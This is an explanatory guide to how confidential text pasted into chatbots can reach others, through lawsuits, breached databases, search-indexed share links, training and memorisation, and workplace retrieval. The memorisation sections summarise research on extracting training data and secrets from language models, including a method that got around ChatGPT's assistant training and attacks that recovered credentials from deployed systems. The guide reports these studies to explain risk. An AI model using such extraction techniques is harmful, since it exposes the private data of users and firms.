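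Both are trial-court decisions that other judges need not follow. If the purchasing manager decides on her own to ask a chatbot how her firm might escape a contract, and the supplier later sues, the firm should expect to hand over that chat. The firm would have a better argument for withholding it if its lawyer had told her to use the chatbot and she had used a business account with a duty of confidentiality. Judge Rakoff observed that a chatbot used at a lawyer's direction might count as the lawyer's agent.

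### Break-ins and open databases

Stored chats can also reach outsiders when security fails. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese chatbot provider DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz reported the exposure. Wiz could not show who else, if anyone, had looked at the logs.

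Staff at the consultancy McKinsey use an internal assistant called Lilli for research and client work. In March 2026, the security start-up CodeWall announced that its automated testing software had gained access to Lilli's database in about two hours. By CodeWall's count, the software could reach 728,000 files and 46.5 million chat messages in readable form. Staff had discussed strategy, mergers and client projects in the messages.

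McKinsey fixed the weakness within hours of learning about it. It said an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing, counted what an intruder could have reached. The number of messages anyone opened may be far smaller.

The exposed database belonged to McKinsey, so a zero-retention agreement with the language model's supplier would not have protected it. Firms that move chat logs into their own cloud accounts take on the same risk. A shorter retention period would have left fewer messages in Lilli's database for CodeWall to find.

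## Indexing: how a shared conversation becomes a search result

Strangers can read a stored chat without hacking if somebody has made a share link for it. Suppose the purchasing manager presses "Share" on the chat about her draft contract and sends the link to one colleague. A few months later, a rival buyer opens the page from Google results and reads the $41 unit price. For that to happen, a search engine must find the page's address and add it to its index, the catalogue it searches for each query.

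### From the share button to the index

When the manager presses the share button, the provider copies the conversation as it stands and puts the copy on a separate web page. Horne (2026), in *Ever shared a Claude chat?*, describes Claude's version as a snapshot that gives readers no access to the rest of the account. A search engine can read a page shared from a personal account because the page opens without a login, but it can't read a page that opens only for members of a company workspace.

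A shared chat's address contains a long random string that nobody can realistically guess. A common format for such strings allows about 5 × 10³⁶ values. If users had shared a million chats and someone tried a billion addresses every second, finding the first chat would take about 170 trillion years on average. But the random string protects the page only while the address stays private, and sharing the page means giving other people the address.

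Search engines find pages with crawlers, programs that download web pages and follow the links on them. Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’* explains that a crawler typically discovers a page only after the site's owner submits its address or a page already in the index links to it. Owners can submit many addresses at once in a sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines. If the manager's colleague posts her link on a public forum to ask what others think of the notice period, a crawler that reads the forum can find it, and she may never learn that he posted it.

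A provider has two main tools for keeping shared pages out of search results. One is robots.txt, a public text file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should not download. The other is noindex, an instruction to search engines to leave a page out of their results. The provider adds it to each page, as a tag in the page's code or in a header that the server sends with the page.

Blocking a page in robots.txt and also marking it noindex is less safe than using noindex alone. A crawler that obeys robots.txt never opens the page, so it never reads the noindex instruction that would keep the page out of search results. The search engine still has the address from the forum and may list it. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* cites a Google employee, Martin Splitt, who advises site owners not to combine the two.

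| | Page without noindex | Page with noindex |
|---|---|---|
| **robots.txt lets the crawler in** | Search engine may list the page and its text | Search engine leaves the page out |
| **robots.txt keeps the crawler out** | Search engine may list the address | Search engine may list the address, because the crawler never reads the instruction |

An address listed this way comes with only limited information, according to an earlier article in Search Engine Journal. If Google has never read the manager's page, a search for the supplier's name should therefore not find it, unless the name appears in the link that led there. But anyone can type "site:" followed by part of a web address to list pages Google holds under that address, then open them one by one.

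Blocking crawlers doesn't remove a page that is already indexed. The owner has to unblock the crawler so it can read a noindex instruction, and Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex* says the crawler may take months to return to a page. Owners who can't wait can ask Google to remove the page from its results.

### ChatGPT, Grok and Claude

Willison (2023), in *Google was accidentally leaking its Bard AI chats into public search results*, reports that Google had failed to set noindex correctly on shared conversations from Bard, the forerunner of Gemini. Users had selected the option "Let anyone with the link see what you've selected." Later cases involved three other companies.

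| | Cause | Warning about search engines | Pages counted | Business content | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, July–August 2025** | Users ticked a box that allowed indexing | Yes | 4,500 to nearly 100,000 | Source code, server settings, a contract | OpenAI removed the box and worked to have the pages delisted |
| **Grok, August 2025** | Share button published pages that search engines were free to index | No | Nearly 300,000 to more than 370,000 | Business details | xAI had announced none when the press reported the case |
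| **Claude, September 2025** | Search engines found addresses despite a robots.txt block | Not reported | Roughly 600 | At least one work-related chat | Did not prevent a recurrence |
| **Claude, July 2026** | The same | No | More than 200 on Google, about 612 on Bing | Project details, meeting notes, business plans | Google stopped listing the chats within days, but not all the documents and apps |

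ChatGPT's users had the clearest warning, because they had to tick a separate box before search engines could list a chat they had chosen to share. After Fast Company found thousands of these chats on Google, OpenAI initially defended the labelling as "sufficiently clear", according to Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*. It then withdrew the option, which its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called a "short-lived experiment" that had made accidental sharing too easy. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, writes that OpenAI "pulled the feature entirely", but OpenAI removed only the box, and users can still create share links.

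Some of the ChatGPT pages contained material that companies try to protect. Melo (2025), in *Mining the Index*, found complete scripts, server configurations and stack traces, which are error reports that can reveal how a company's software works internally. Melo published this on the blog of a company that sells protection against such leaks, and he doesn't report how many pages he examined. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a business owner who had asked ChatGPT to write a contract and named the business. Another user had uploaded what they described as OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for visitors to its headquarters.

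During the ChatGPT episode, Elon Musk promoted Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, as the alternative, posting "Grok FTW" (for the win). Three weeks later, Forbes revealed that Grok's share button put every shared chat on a page that search engines could index, with no box to tick and no warning. The pages included business details and at least one password. Neither of the two users Forbes contacted had known that their chats were public.

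The exposure of shared Claude chats came to light over the weekend of 25 and 26 July 2026, when a Reddit user posted a "site:" search that listed them. The BBC's report, republished by Hiru News, describes a request for help with an unpublished blog post on cloud security, which gave details of a corporate project. Other users had apparently done confidential research for their employers, and some had pasted in transcripts of private conversations. *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (Schneier, 2026) mentions meeting notes and a dashboard apparently built to analyse medical billing data.

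The dashboard was probably an artifact, Anthropic's name for a document, spreadsheet or small app that a user makes with Claude. Users publish artifacts separately from chats. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that on Monday 27 July its reporters could no longer find chats on Google but could still find artifacts, including business plans, diagrams of companies' computing infrastructure and planning documents for a clinical trial. Axios could not immediately verify who had made them or whether the information in them was real. A business plan made with a chatbot may contain invented figures or describe a company that doesn't exist, so a search result alone does not show that a firm has exposed confidential information.

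### Why the counts differ

The two ChatGPT figures describe the same episode. The figure of more than 4,500 in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT chats are showing up in Google Search* came from a "site:" search on Google. 404 Media's figure of nearly 100,000 conversations came from a dataset that an anonymous researcher had compiled. According to Dataconomy, a technology news site, the dataset showed that the problem was more than twenty times larger than it had first appeared.

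A "site:" search is a quick check that can't give an exact count of indexed conversations. Search Engine Journal notes that such searches work differently from ordinary ones, and the total that a search engine displays is an estimate. That total also covers only one index at one moment. The dataset is better evidence of scale because somebody had collected the actual conversations.

The gap between the Grok figures is smaller. The BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* reports nearly 300,000 chats on Google alone on a single Thursday. Nolan's figure of more than 370,000 covers "search engines" in general. Different days or different search engines could explain the difference.

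In 2026, Reddit users found more than 200 Claude chats across at least 25 pages of Google results. WIRED got about 612 results from Bing after Google had stopped returning any. Some chats were probably in both indexes, so the figures can't be added. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports that Brave and DuckDuckGo also listed Claude chats. Claude's totals are much smaller than Grok's, but they come from the same method that gave 4,500 for ChatGPT, and the true number may be many times higher.

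None of these figures measures harm. Nolan describes "hundreds" of sensitive prompts among the 370,000 Grok chats, and people may have published some of the pages on purpose. Marketers were already discussing whether to publish Grok conversations that mentioned their products, in the hope of ranking higher on Google.

### DeepSeek and Google Search Console

Two articles from July 2026 name companies whose shared chats had turned up in search results, and neither includes the Chinese provider DeepSeek. Search Engine Journal names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. DeepSeek's absence is only weak evidence that it had no such case, because each article omits a company the other names. DeepSeek's documented exposure, the open database that Wiz found in January 2025,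 involved neither share links nor a search engine's index. A report of "DeepSeek chats exposed online" could easily refer to that database.

Another set of ChatGPT prompts surfaced in autumn 2025 by a different route, through Google Search Console. This tool shows website managers which searches led Google to display their pages. These searches are normally a few words long. Belanger (2025), in *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet*, reports that from September some managers saw entries of more than 300 characters that read like requests to a chatbot for help with relationships or business problems.

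Only the users' side of the conversation appeared, as search queries. The prompts had most likely reached Google as searches, perhaps when ChatGPT looked something up on the web. If so, the users had not pressed a share button and there was no public page for a crawler to find, so neither checking share links nor using noindex would have prevented the exposure. The audience was also much smaller, because site managers see only the searches that led to their own sites. But if an employee had pasted a paragraph of a confidential contract, a stranger who ran an unrelated website might have read it.

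### Who was responsible for the Claude listings

Anthropic told reporters in both 2025 and 2026 that it does not send search engines lists or sitemaps of shared chats. Its 2026 statement, which Horne prints, added that outsiders cannot guess or find a link unless a user passes it on. Schneier summarizes Anthropic's view as "it's not their problem". Google told reporters that website owners decide what search engines may list and that it always respects their instructions.

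Anthropic is probably right about how the addresses got out. They are unguessable, and Google also thought that users might have posted them on forums or social media. A "site:" search returned only a few hundred results, and it would probably have returned far more if Anthropic had given Google a list of every shared chat.

Pixel Envy points out, however, that WIRED's report does not establish whether Anthropic's actions or its users' led to the indexing. Pixel Envy also quotes Forbes's 2025 interview with a Claude user who said they had never posted their work-related chat online. That user may have forgotten, or the person who received the link may have posted it. Anthropic told TechCrunch that links sent in private messages will not be indexed, but this is true only if every recipient also keeps them private.

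Once a search engine had a page's address, Anthropic's settings affected whether the page appeared in results. Critics said Anthropic had left out noindex, and WIRED found no such tag on a sample of the exposed pages. But Search Engine Journal found a noindex header on a live share page on 27 July, and Daniel J. Glover, an independent IT consultant, had reported the same conflict the day before. WIRED may have checked only the pages' code, where a header does not show, or Anthropic may have added the header that weekend.

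The disagreement hardly matters for Google, because its crawler could not have read a noindex instruction while it obeyed Anthropic's robots.txt file. WIRED found from archived copies that the file had barred crawlers from shared chats since at least September 2025. Some developers quoted by Tech2 argued that Anthropic should block indexing of shared links by default. Anthropic had tried to do something like this, but it used robots.txt, which controls whether crawlers download a page, rather than noindex, which controls whether search engines list it.

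Anthropic had ten months to notice the missing tag. In September 2025, Forbes found roughly 600 Claude chats on Google and Bing, and Anthropic replied that it used robots.txt to keep crawlers away. Forbes pointed out at the time that this was not guaranteed to keep the pages out of search results. Anthropic did not answer WIRED's questions about the tag.

The robots.txt block also keeps out crawlers that obey it but copy pages for other purposes, such as training language models. If Anthropic removed the block for all crawlers, these could read the full text of every shared chat whose address they found. Anthropic could instead let in only the search engines' crawlers to read the noindex instruction. Search Engine Journal found no separate rule for Google's crawler in Anthropic's robots.txt file.

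Google's defence is accurate but omits its choice to list the addresses of some pages it is blocked from reading. When other sites link to a page blocked by robots.txt, Google doesn't read the page but may still list its address. WIRED writes, less precisely, that Google ignores robots.txt in such cases. Google's documentation has long explained the practice, however, and a company that runs a large public website can reasonably be expected to know it.

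Users could not be expected to know this. Claude's sharing instructions, as quoted by 9to5Mac, state that "anyone with the link can view the chat snapshot," which most people would take to mean that no one else can. The BBC found no mention of search engines beside the share option. 404 Media's *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* suggests that users probably did not realise what a public link could lead to.

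A clearer warning would have helped some users, but the ChatGPT case suggests it would not have been enough. OpenAI's users had to tick a box to make their chats searchable, and many apparently ticked it without understanding the result. Someone who wants a colleague's opinion on a contract is thinking about the colleague and may click through any warning. A correctly configured noindex instruction would have protected these users whether or not they read the warning. Users or their recipients probably made the Claude addresses public, but Anthropic could have used that instruction to keep the pages off Google, and it had already been warned once.

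### What removal from search leaves behind

Removing a page from Google's results doesn't take the page down. Nolan found that many of the exposed Claude links still opened after the chats had disappeared from Google. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* explains that only the site's owner can remove the page itself, and that other search engines may keep listing it. Bing was still doing so when WIRED published its report.

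The manager can close the page herself by disabling the link, but this doesn't immediately clear the search results. Tom's Guide warned ChatGPT users that a deleted page may remain visible in cached copies until search engines update their indexes. If Claude turned her contract into an artifact and she published it, she has to unpublish that separately. Published artifacts stayed in Google's results longer than the chats did. *Think before you link*, a note from the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, reported in August 2026 that a "site:" search still returned a list of artifacts.

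Copies on other websites are harder to remove. The Internet Archive is a nonprofit library that saves web pages so people can read them after the originals change or disappear. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes how a researcher found that many shared conversations there. Neither the chatbot's provider nor Google can delete them. If the manager's contract is among them, she has to find the copy and ask the Archive to take it down.

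A company cannot find private copies of shared chats by searching. Reddit users saved and circulated some of the Claude chats before Google stopped listing them. A dataset of ChatGPT conversations still existed after OpenAI withdrew the option that made them searchable, and 404 Media's reporters had access to it. The researcher behind the dataset is anonymous, so a company cannot ask whether it contains their documents.

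## Training: whether a pasted secret can return in someone else's answer

Many employers fear that a chatbot will learn a secret from one customer and repeat it to another. In the purchasing manager's case, a buyer at a rival firm would ask his chatbot what her supplier charges, and it would answer $41 per unit. This could happen only if the provider trained a later model on her chat and that model produced the price for him. Account memory cannot cause it, because it carries information only between her own chats.

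### Which conversations providers train on

Providers usually train on chats from personal accounts by default, including paid ones. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists the Free, Plus and Pro plans as sharing data unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. Google trains on Gemini chats while Keep Activity is on, which is the default for adults according to Mireshghallah and Li's *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six American developers and found that all of them trained on users' chats by default. Microsoft's updated Copilot app is now an exception.

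Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only with the user's explicit permission. In August 2025 it announced new terms and gave existing users until 8 October to answer a pop-up about training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), a note for a project that tracks companies' terms, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the policy now allows training unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are fair, but Wheeler's is more useful to an employer, since some employees will click through a pop-up without reading it.

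The new terms cover only new or resumed chats. If the manager had pasted her contract into Claude in July 2025 and never returned to that chat, they would not have applied to it, but if she had resumed the chat in November with the setting on, Anthropic could have trained on the whole conversation, including the contract.

The table shows when three providers may train on a conversation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
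|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal account** | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Yes, while Keep Activity is on |
| **Temporary or incognito chat** | No | No | No |
| **Chat the user rates, after opting out** | Yes, the whole conversation | Yes, the whole conversation | Yes, with up to 24 hours of chats |
| **Business account** | No, unless the organisation opts in | Consumer terms do not apply | Not outside the customer's domain without permission |

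A firm can override the default that keeps business data out of training. OpenAI lets organisations that use its programming interface share their prompts and answers for training, and they can turn on sharing for a single project. Whoever turns it on may not be the person who promised a supplier confidentiality.

### Exceptions to an opt-out

Rating an answer is the exception an employee is most likely to trigger by accident. Even if the manager has turned training off, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation when she rates a reply. Mireshghallah and Li object that a small action overrides a setting the user deliberately chose. They report the same effect from screens where users pick the better of two answers.

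Other exceptions depend on the product. OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, has a separate setting for the files and other context it works with, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change that setting. In Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work, OpenAI may train on sessions from personal accounts even when the general setting is off. Google's settings do not stop the company from anonymising chats and using the resulting data to improve its services.

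Anthropic doesn't train on raw content that Claude reads through a connector, such as a link to the user's Google Drive, but it may train on the same text if the user copies it into the chat. If Claude reads the contract through a connector and quotes a price from it, that price could still count as part of the conversation, because the exclusion is only for raw content.

Opting out also does nothing about training that has already happened. OpenAI's promise covers only new conversations, so a manager who opts out on Tuesday does not withdraw what she pasted on Monday. Deleting Monday's chat can keep it out of later training, but it doesn't change a model already trained on it, because the chat's effect is spread across the model's weights and not stored as an entry that can be deleted. Mireshghallah and Li note that Grok users can stop future training on their data but cannot remove it from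 models xAI has already trained. In practice, the effect lasts until the provider retires the model, and a successor trained on the same data could learn the text again.

### Public share pages

A user's training setting applies to the chats in her account, but a share link puts a copy on the open web. OpenAI trains on freely accessible web pages, including forums and public posts, and its crawler for this purpose is GPTBot. If the manager used Claude with training turned off and her colleague posted the link on a forum, Anthropic would have to honor her choice, but another developer whose crawler found the page would not.

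Anthropic's robots.txt file disallows crawling of shared chats, so a crawler that follows the file would not read hers. But the file does not apply to other websites, and somebody may have pasted the contract's text into the forum or saved the page elsewhere.

OpenAI's description shows only that this route is possible in principle. It does not identify shared chats among the pages OpenAI has collected, and a crawled page must still go through the same filtering and training as any other text.

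### Keeping and selecting the chat

Six things have to happen for the rival to learn the price from a model trained on the manager's account. The provider must keep her chat and select it for training. The price must survive filtering, and the model must memorise it. The rival must then get the model to output it and recognise it as genuine.

The provider will probably keep the chat, since saved chats normally stay in a personal account until the user deletes them. But the manager could have used a temporary chat, or deleted the chat before the provider assembled its next training set. An employer can ask staff to do either, but it can't easily check a personal account.

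It is harder to judge whether an eligible chat will be selected for training, because providers reserve the right to use such chats without promising to use them all. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which state law requires, lists users among its sources of data and gives the size of its datasets as trillions of tokens, but does not give the share of eligible chats selected. If a dataset had five trillion tokens and the manager's contract had 5,000, the contract would be a billionth of the total. Models can sometimes reproduce passages that occur only once in their training data, so even that small a share would not rule out a model repeating the contract's price.

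### What filtering removes

Before training, providers try to remove sensitive details, and Anthropic also separates each chat from the user's ID, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes Privacy Filter, a model the company built to detect and mask personal information in training data.

OpenAI has since released a version that anyone can run, so outsiders can better see what such a filter catches. It reads a text once and labels passages in eight categories: people's names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and "secrets" such as passwords and access keys. In OpenAI's sample e-mail about a product launch, the filter masks the names, the contact details, a file number and the launch date, but a reader can still see that the company has revised the timeline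 for its second-quarter rollout.

The filter should therefore remove the name and mobile number of the supplier's sales manager from the contract, but the $41 unit price and the description of an unpatented valve fit none of the eight categories. Such filters protect a customer list much better than information about a firm's negotiating position.

Even within its categories, the filter missed 2% of the personal details on a standard test, and OpenAI warns that it can overlook unusual identifiers. However, OpenAI uses an adapted version internally and may have trained it to detect more categories. Adapting the filter with a small amount of extra training raised its F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms, from 54% to 96% on one specialised set of documents.

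### When a model has memorised something

Researchers call text extractable if somebody can get the model to reproduce it. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) defines a string as k-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and appears in at most k training examples. A software licence that occurs on thousands of web pages has a high k, and a model reproducing it is not a concern. If the manager's price clause came from her one chat and a model could reproduce it, k would be 1, the most worrying case.

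The idea of k-eidetic memorisation comes from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. In 2021 they had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate large amounts of text, then picked out passages likely to come from its training data. Some contained sensitive information. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training text from several models and found a way around the later training that makes ChatGPT behave as an assistant. These studies showed that large models can repeat individual documents, but they tested older models, and extracting text from a model's general training data is different from extracting a chat.

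Later work by Carlini's group, which Al Sahili and colleagues summarise, found that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage occurs in training, and how much of the preceding text the tester supplies. Newer commercial models are probably far larger than GPT-2, which raises the risk that one could reproduce the manager's contract, but the contract's single appearance lowers that risk.

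Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, would reproduce passages that occurred exactly once in its training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 passages and tried to recover the next 50. Their best method of generating text produced the exact continuation as its top answer for 50.7% of the passages, so a model can reproduce text that it was trained on only once. But the passages came from a set compiled for a data-extraction contest, and 50.7% is not the rate for ordinary training text.

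Cooper and colleagues give a better estimate of that rate. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, again supplying 50 tokens and checking whether the model produced the next 50. It reproduced 0.74% of the passages. It also reproduced one of 5,000 comparable passages from entries written after its training ended, which the researchers traced to text that was probably in its training data from another source. Wikipedia is widely copied, so the rate for a private contract would presumably be lower.

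Cooper and colleagues also argue that the usual definition of extractable text is too loose. On their account, a passage counts only if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable text it has never seen, and if somebody could realistically obtain it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of producing a passage, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of getting it at least once. Some passages in the tests had probabilities near 10⁻²¹, which is still too high to be explained by good guessing. Getting one of those with the same 95% chance would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

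The difference is large for whole books too. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by this test, but only 12.3% was extractable within 100,000 attempts. The researchers found essentially no memorisation of *Killer Instinct*, another novel in the training data. A model may therefore not memorise a text it was trained on, and even text it has memorised may never appear in an answer.

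### Secrets planted in training data

In October 2026, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues published *Unmasking the Secret Code*, which reports experiments closer to the manager's situation. They studied fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on examples of requests and good answers. This training rewards the model for predicting the answer from the request, but not for predicting the request itself.

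They took about 10,000 customer queries to a bank and replaced some of them with 64 invented customers' requests, each with a random four-digit code. The answer always included the code. In one version of the training data the request showed the code as well, and in another it had the word "redacted" in its place. After fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, they hid the code and had the model score all 10,000 possible codes. Their measure, exposure, depends on the true code's rank in that list:

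exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank)

Exposure is 13.29 when the true code ranks first and 1 when it ranks 5,000th, which is about what chance would produce. When the request had shown the code, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions, equivalent to a median rank of about 4,350th or worse. When the request had hidden the code, the median code ranked first by 16 repetitions.

This happens because a model can do well in training by copying the answer whenever it is already in the request. When the researchers put a different code in the request, the model trained on visible codes always gave the new one. It had learned to copy codes from requests, but not which code belonged to which customer.

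This is reassuring for someone who pastes a contract. The $41 is in the manager's prompt, so a model fine-tuned on her chat would mostly learn to read prices out of contracts. But if the provider trains the model to predict her prompt as well as the reply, the model is also being trained to produce the price itself. OpenAI's help page says only that ChatGPT improves "by further training on the conversations people have with it." Filtering could also do harm if it removed a password from the prompt but missed it in the reply, because those are the conditions in which the models memorised codes best.

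How well a model memorizes a secret depends on when the secret appears in training and what other secrets the data contains, as well as on how often it appears. When hidden codes each appeared eight times and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was constant, median exposure was 3.68 if the appearances came early in training and 13.29 if they came late. When the learning rate shrank over time, late appearances had the least effect. In a related test on screenshots, codes that appeared once had a median rank of about 1,160th among 20,000 candidates, which rose to about 157th when the training data also contained other codes repeated many times. The median rank of codes that appeared twice rose from about 20th to first.

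A provider that plants a few secrets in its training data and fails to recover them therefore cannot conclude that its customers' secrets are safe. The worst result also cannot be applied to ChatGPT, because these runs used small training sets in which the planted secrets made up a noticeable share.

### Training on customers' conversations

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, attacked bots that make bookings. Such a bot turns a conversation into a short structured record, containing details such as a restaurant, type of food, time and phone number, and then acts on it. The researchers tried to recover records from the training data without seeing the conversations.

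The attackers generated many candidates, ranked them, and checked the top 100 against the real records. When they started with no information, up to 67% of the individual values they extracted were real, but at most 26% of the complete records were. When they already had part of a record, the best results rose to 100% for individual values and over 70% for complete records. These percentages are shares of the attackers' top-ranked guesses, not of the training data. The attackers could not recover the customers' own sentences, because the bot had learned to predict only the records and replies.

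This seems to conflict with the OpenAI experiments, because the customers had stated the values in the conversations, where a bot could have copied them. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the values are ordinary. A restaurant bot can produce "Chinese food, north of the town" without remembering any particular customer, whereas a random four-digit code is hard to guess. Zhang and colleagues also found that bots memorised more because each turn of a conversation repeated parts of the record in the training data. They discuss making the bot copy values directly from the conversation as one remedy, which fits what Schwarzschild and colleagues found.

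The attack also relied on seeing the probabilities the bot assigned to words, which many commercial services hide. It is most relevant to a firm that fine-tunes a support bot on its own customers' conversations. A promise from the model's supplier not to train on the firm's text does not protect those customers from the firm's own bot, because the firm itself chooses the training data.

### Drawing the price out and recognising it

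A model usually needs a cue to reproduce memorised text. The researchers could recover the contest passages because they had the exact 50 tokens that came before each one. The rival buyer does not have the manager's contract. He might have a standard form with the same opening, but thousands of other contracts share that opening and continue with different prices. The supplier, or a former employee with an earlier draft, could give a more exact cue, but would have less need of a chatbot because they would already know much of the contract.

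Providers also train models to hold back private information. OpenAI's measures concern information about individuals. One of Anthropic's principles for Claude also covers confidential information belonging to others, but a figure such as "$41 per unit" has nothing to mark it as confidential. Determined attackers can get past some of these defences. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering credentials from three deployed systems and names public code and private development files as possible sources of such secrets.

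An attacker can check a recovered access key by trying it, but the rival has no such way to check a price. If he asked twenty times what the supplier charges, he might get twenty plausible numbers, one of them $41. The model's confidence would be a poor guide to which was real. Al Sahili and colleagues compared a range of methods for picking the true continuation from a set of candidates. Most did about as well as choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability, and a few did slightly better. Even a correct price would be almost no evidence of memorisation, because a model can guess a number that short.

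One objection to requiring recognition at all is that the rival might believe the $41 without good reason and use it in a negotiation, which would hurt the manager's firm. But he might equally believe one of the nineteen wrong prices, which would harm someone without any leak.

### Multiplying the chances

The percentages in this table are made up for illustration. Each is the chance that a step happens, given that the earlier steps have happened. The middle columns compare the manager's contract with a confidential price list that a supplier has sent to hundreds of customers, many of whose employees paste it into personal accounts.

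| Step | Contract pasted once | Price list pasted by many | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps the chat | 90% | 100% | User and firm |
| Provider selects it | 10% | 90% | Firm, by choice of account |
| Price survives filtering | 80% | 90% | Provider, or firm by removing the price first |
| Model memorises it extractably | 0.1% | 5% | Provider |
| Another user draws it out | 0.1% | 5% | Provider, in part |
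| That user recognises it | 10% | 50% | Hardly anyone |
| **All six** | **about 1 in 140 million** | **about 1 in 1,000** | |

The main reason to doubt that an ordinary contract will come back in a stranger's answer is that small chances multiply into very small ones. But the estimate is only as reliable as its weakest inputs. If the figures for memorisation and for extracting the price were each a hundred times too low, the chance would be about 1 in 14,000; if each were a hundred times too high, about 1 in 1.4 trillion.

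The steps also tend to become more likely together. If a price list is repeated often, it is easier to memorise, more customers know how it begins, and more people could recognise the figures. An average across all pasted documents would hide the far higher risk for a few, such as shared passwords and standard price lists.

The firm has most influence over the first step, whether its text is selected for training. A business account that excludes training brings the chance of selection close to zero, so the chance of the secret returning in someone else's answer falls too, however well the model memorises. If the manager replaced $41 with "X" before pasting, she could still ask about the notice period, and there would be no price to memorise. The replacement would also protect the price if the chat were exposed through a share link or a break-in.

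### Reported leaks and the attention memorisation receives

Mireshghallah and Li cite several recent incidents as evidence of gaps in enforcement, including Grok conversations exposed through public links, more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details on criminal markets, and Samsung employees pasting company data into ChatGPT. In none of these incidents did a model repeat one customer's text to another.

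A leak through training would be difficult to confirm. The firm would need a record of the other user's answer, and the answer would have to match the secret too closely and at too great a length to be a guess. The firm would also have to rule out other sources, such as a public copy, a search result or a file the chatbot could access. Then it would need evidence that the provider had trained that version of the model on the employee's chat, which usually only the provider could supply. Amazon warned staff in 2023 after ChatGPT produced answers resembling internal material, but that resemblance met few of these conditions.

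The lack of a confirmed case would therefore be weak evidence that such leaks never happen. It would be somewhat stronger evidence that they are not common, because companies that recognised their own secrets in a chatbot's answers would have good reason to complain. A single confirmed case would prove that all six steps can occur together, but it would be weak evidence of how often they do.

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers pay too much attention to memorisation. They classified 1,322 papers on privacy in AI from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92% dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection against direct leakage of chats. Less than 8% dealt with the other dangers they identify: AI agents that pass on a user's data, models that infer personal details from harmless-looking text, and search tools that assemble scattered facts about a person.

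The 92% figure supports the claim in the title *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* less than it first appears to, because it combines papers on memorisation with papers on protecting chats, which is close to what an employer needs. A count of papers also doesn't measure harm. Researchers may write about memorisation because they can plant a secret and test for it, whereas an outsider cannot easily study a provider's access logs. But the paper's broader point holds for the manager, because her price could reach a rival through a single forwarded link, without any of the six steps.

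Memorisation deserves some attention because it is so hard to reverse. The manager can quickly disable a share link or delete a chat, but if a model already in service has memorised her price, neither she nor her firm can remove it.

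## Retrieval: when a workplace assistant shows staff the wrong files

An employee can read a colleague's salary in a chatbot's answer even if no model has memorised it. Many firms connect an assistant to their own e-mail and files, and it fetches text from them while it answers. This is called retrieval, and it is how the purchasing manager's chatbot found the ninety-day notice period in her firm's template. Most of the reported cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft counts over 30 million paid Copilot licences, which is only about 6.75% of Microsoft 365's users (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*).

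### From a question to an answer

The software first needs an index of the firm's documents. Microsoft builds one for the whole company from text files on SharePoint, its system for storing and sharing documents, and one for each user from that person's mailbox and the documents they work with. Besides the words, the index stores vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. If the manager looks for an e-mail in which a colleague praised a supplier's design work, the software can find one that contains "amazed" but not "praise".

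When she types a question, Copilot searches the index and leaves out anything she isn't allowed to open. It adds the best-matching passages to her question and sends the longer prompt to the language model, which writes an answer from the text in its context window. Copilot checks the index once more and returns the reply, usually with links to the documents it used. Microsoft does not use the retrieved text to train its underlying models.

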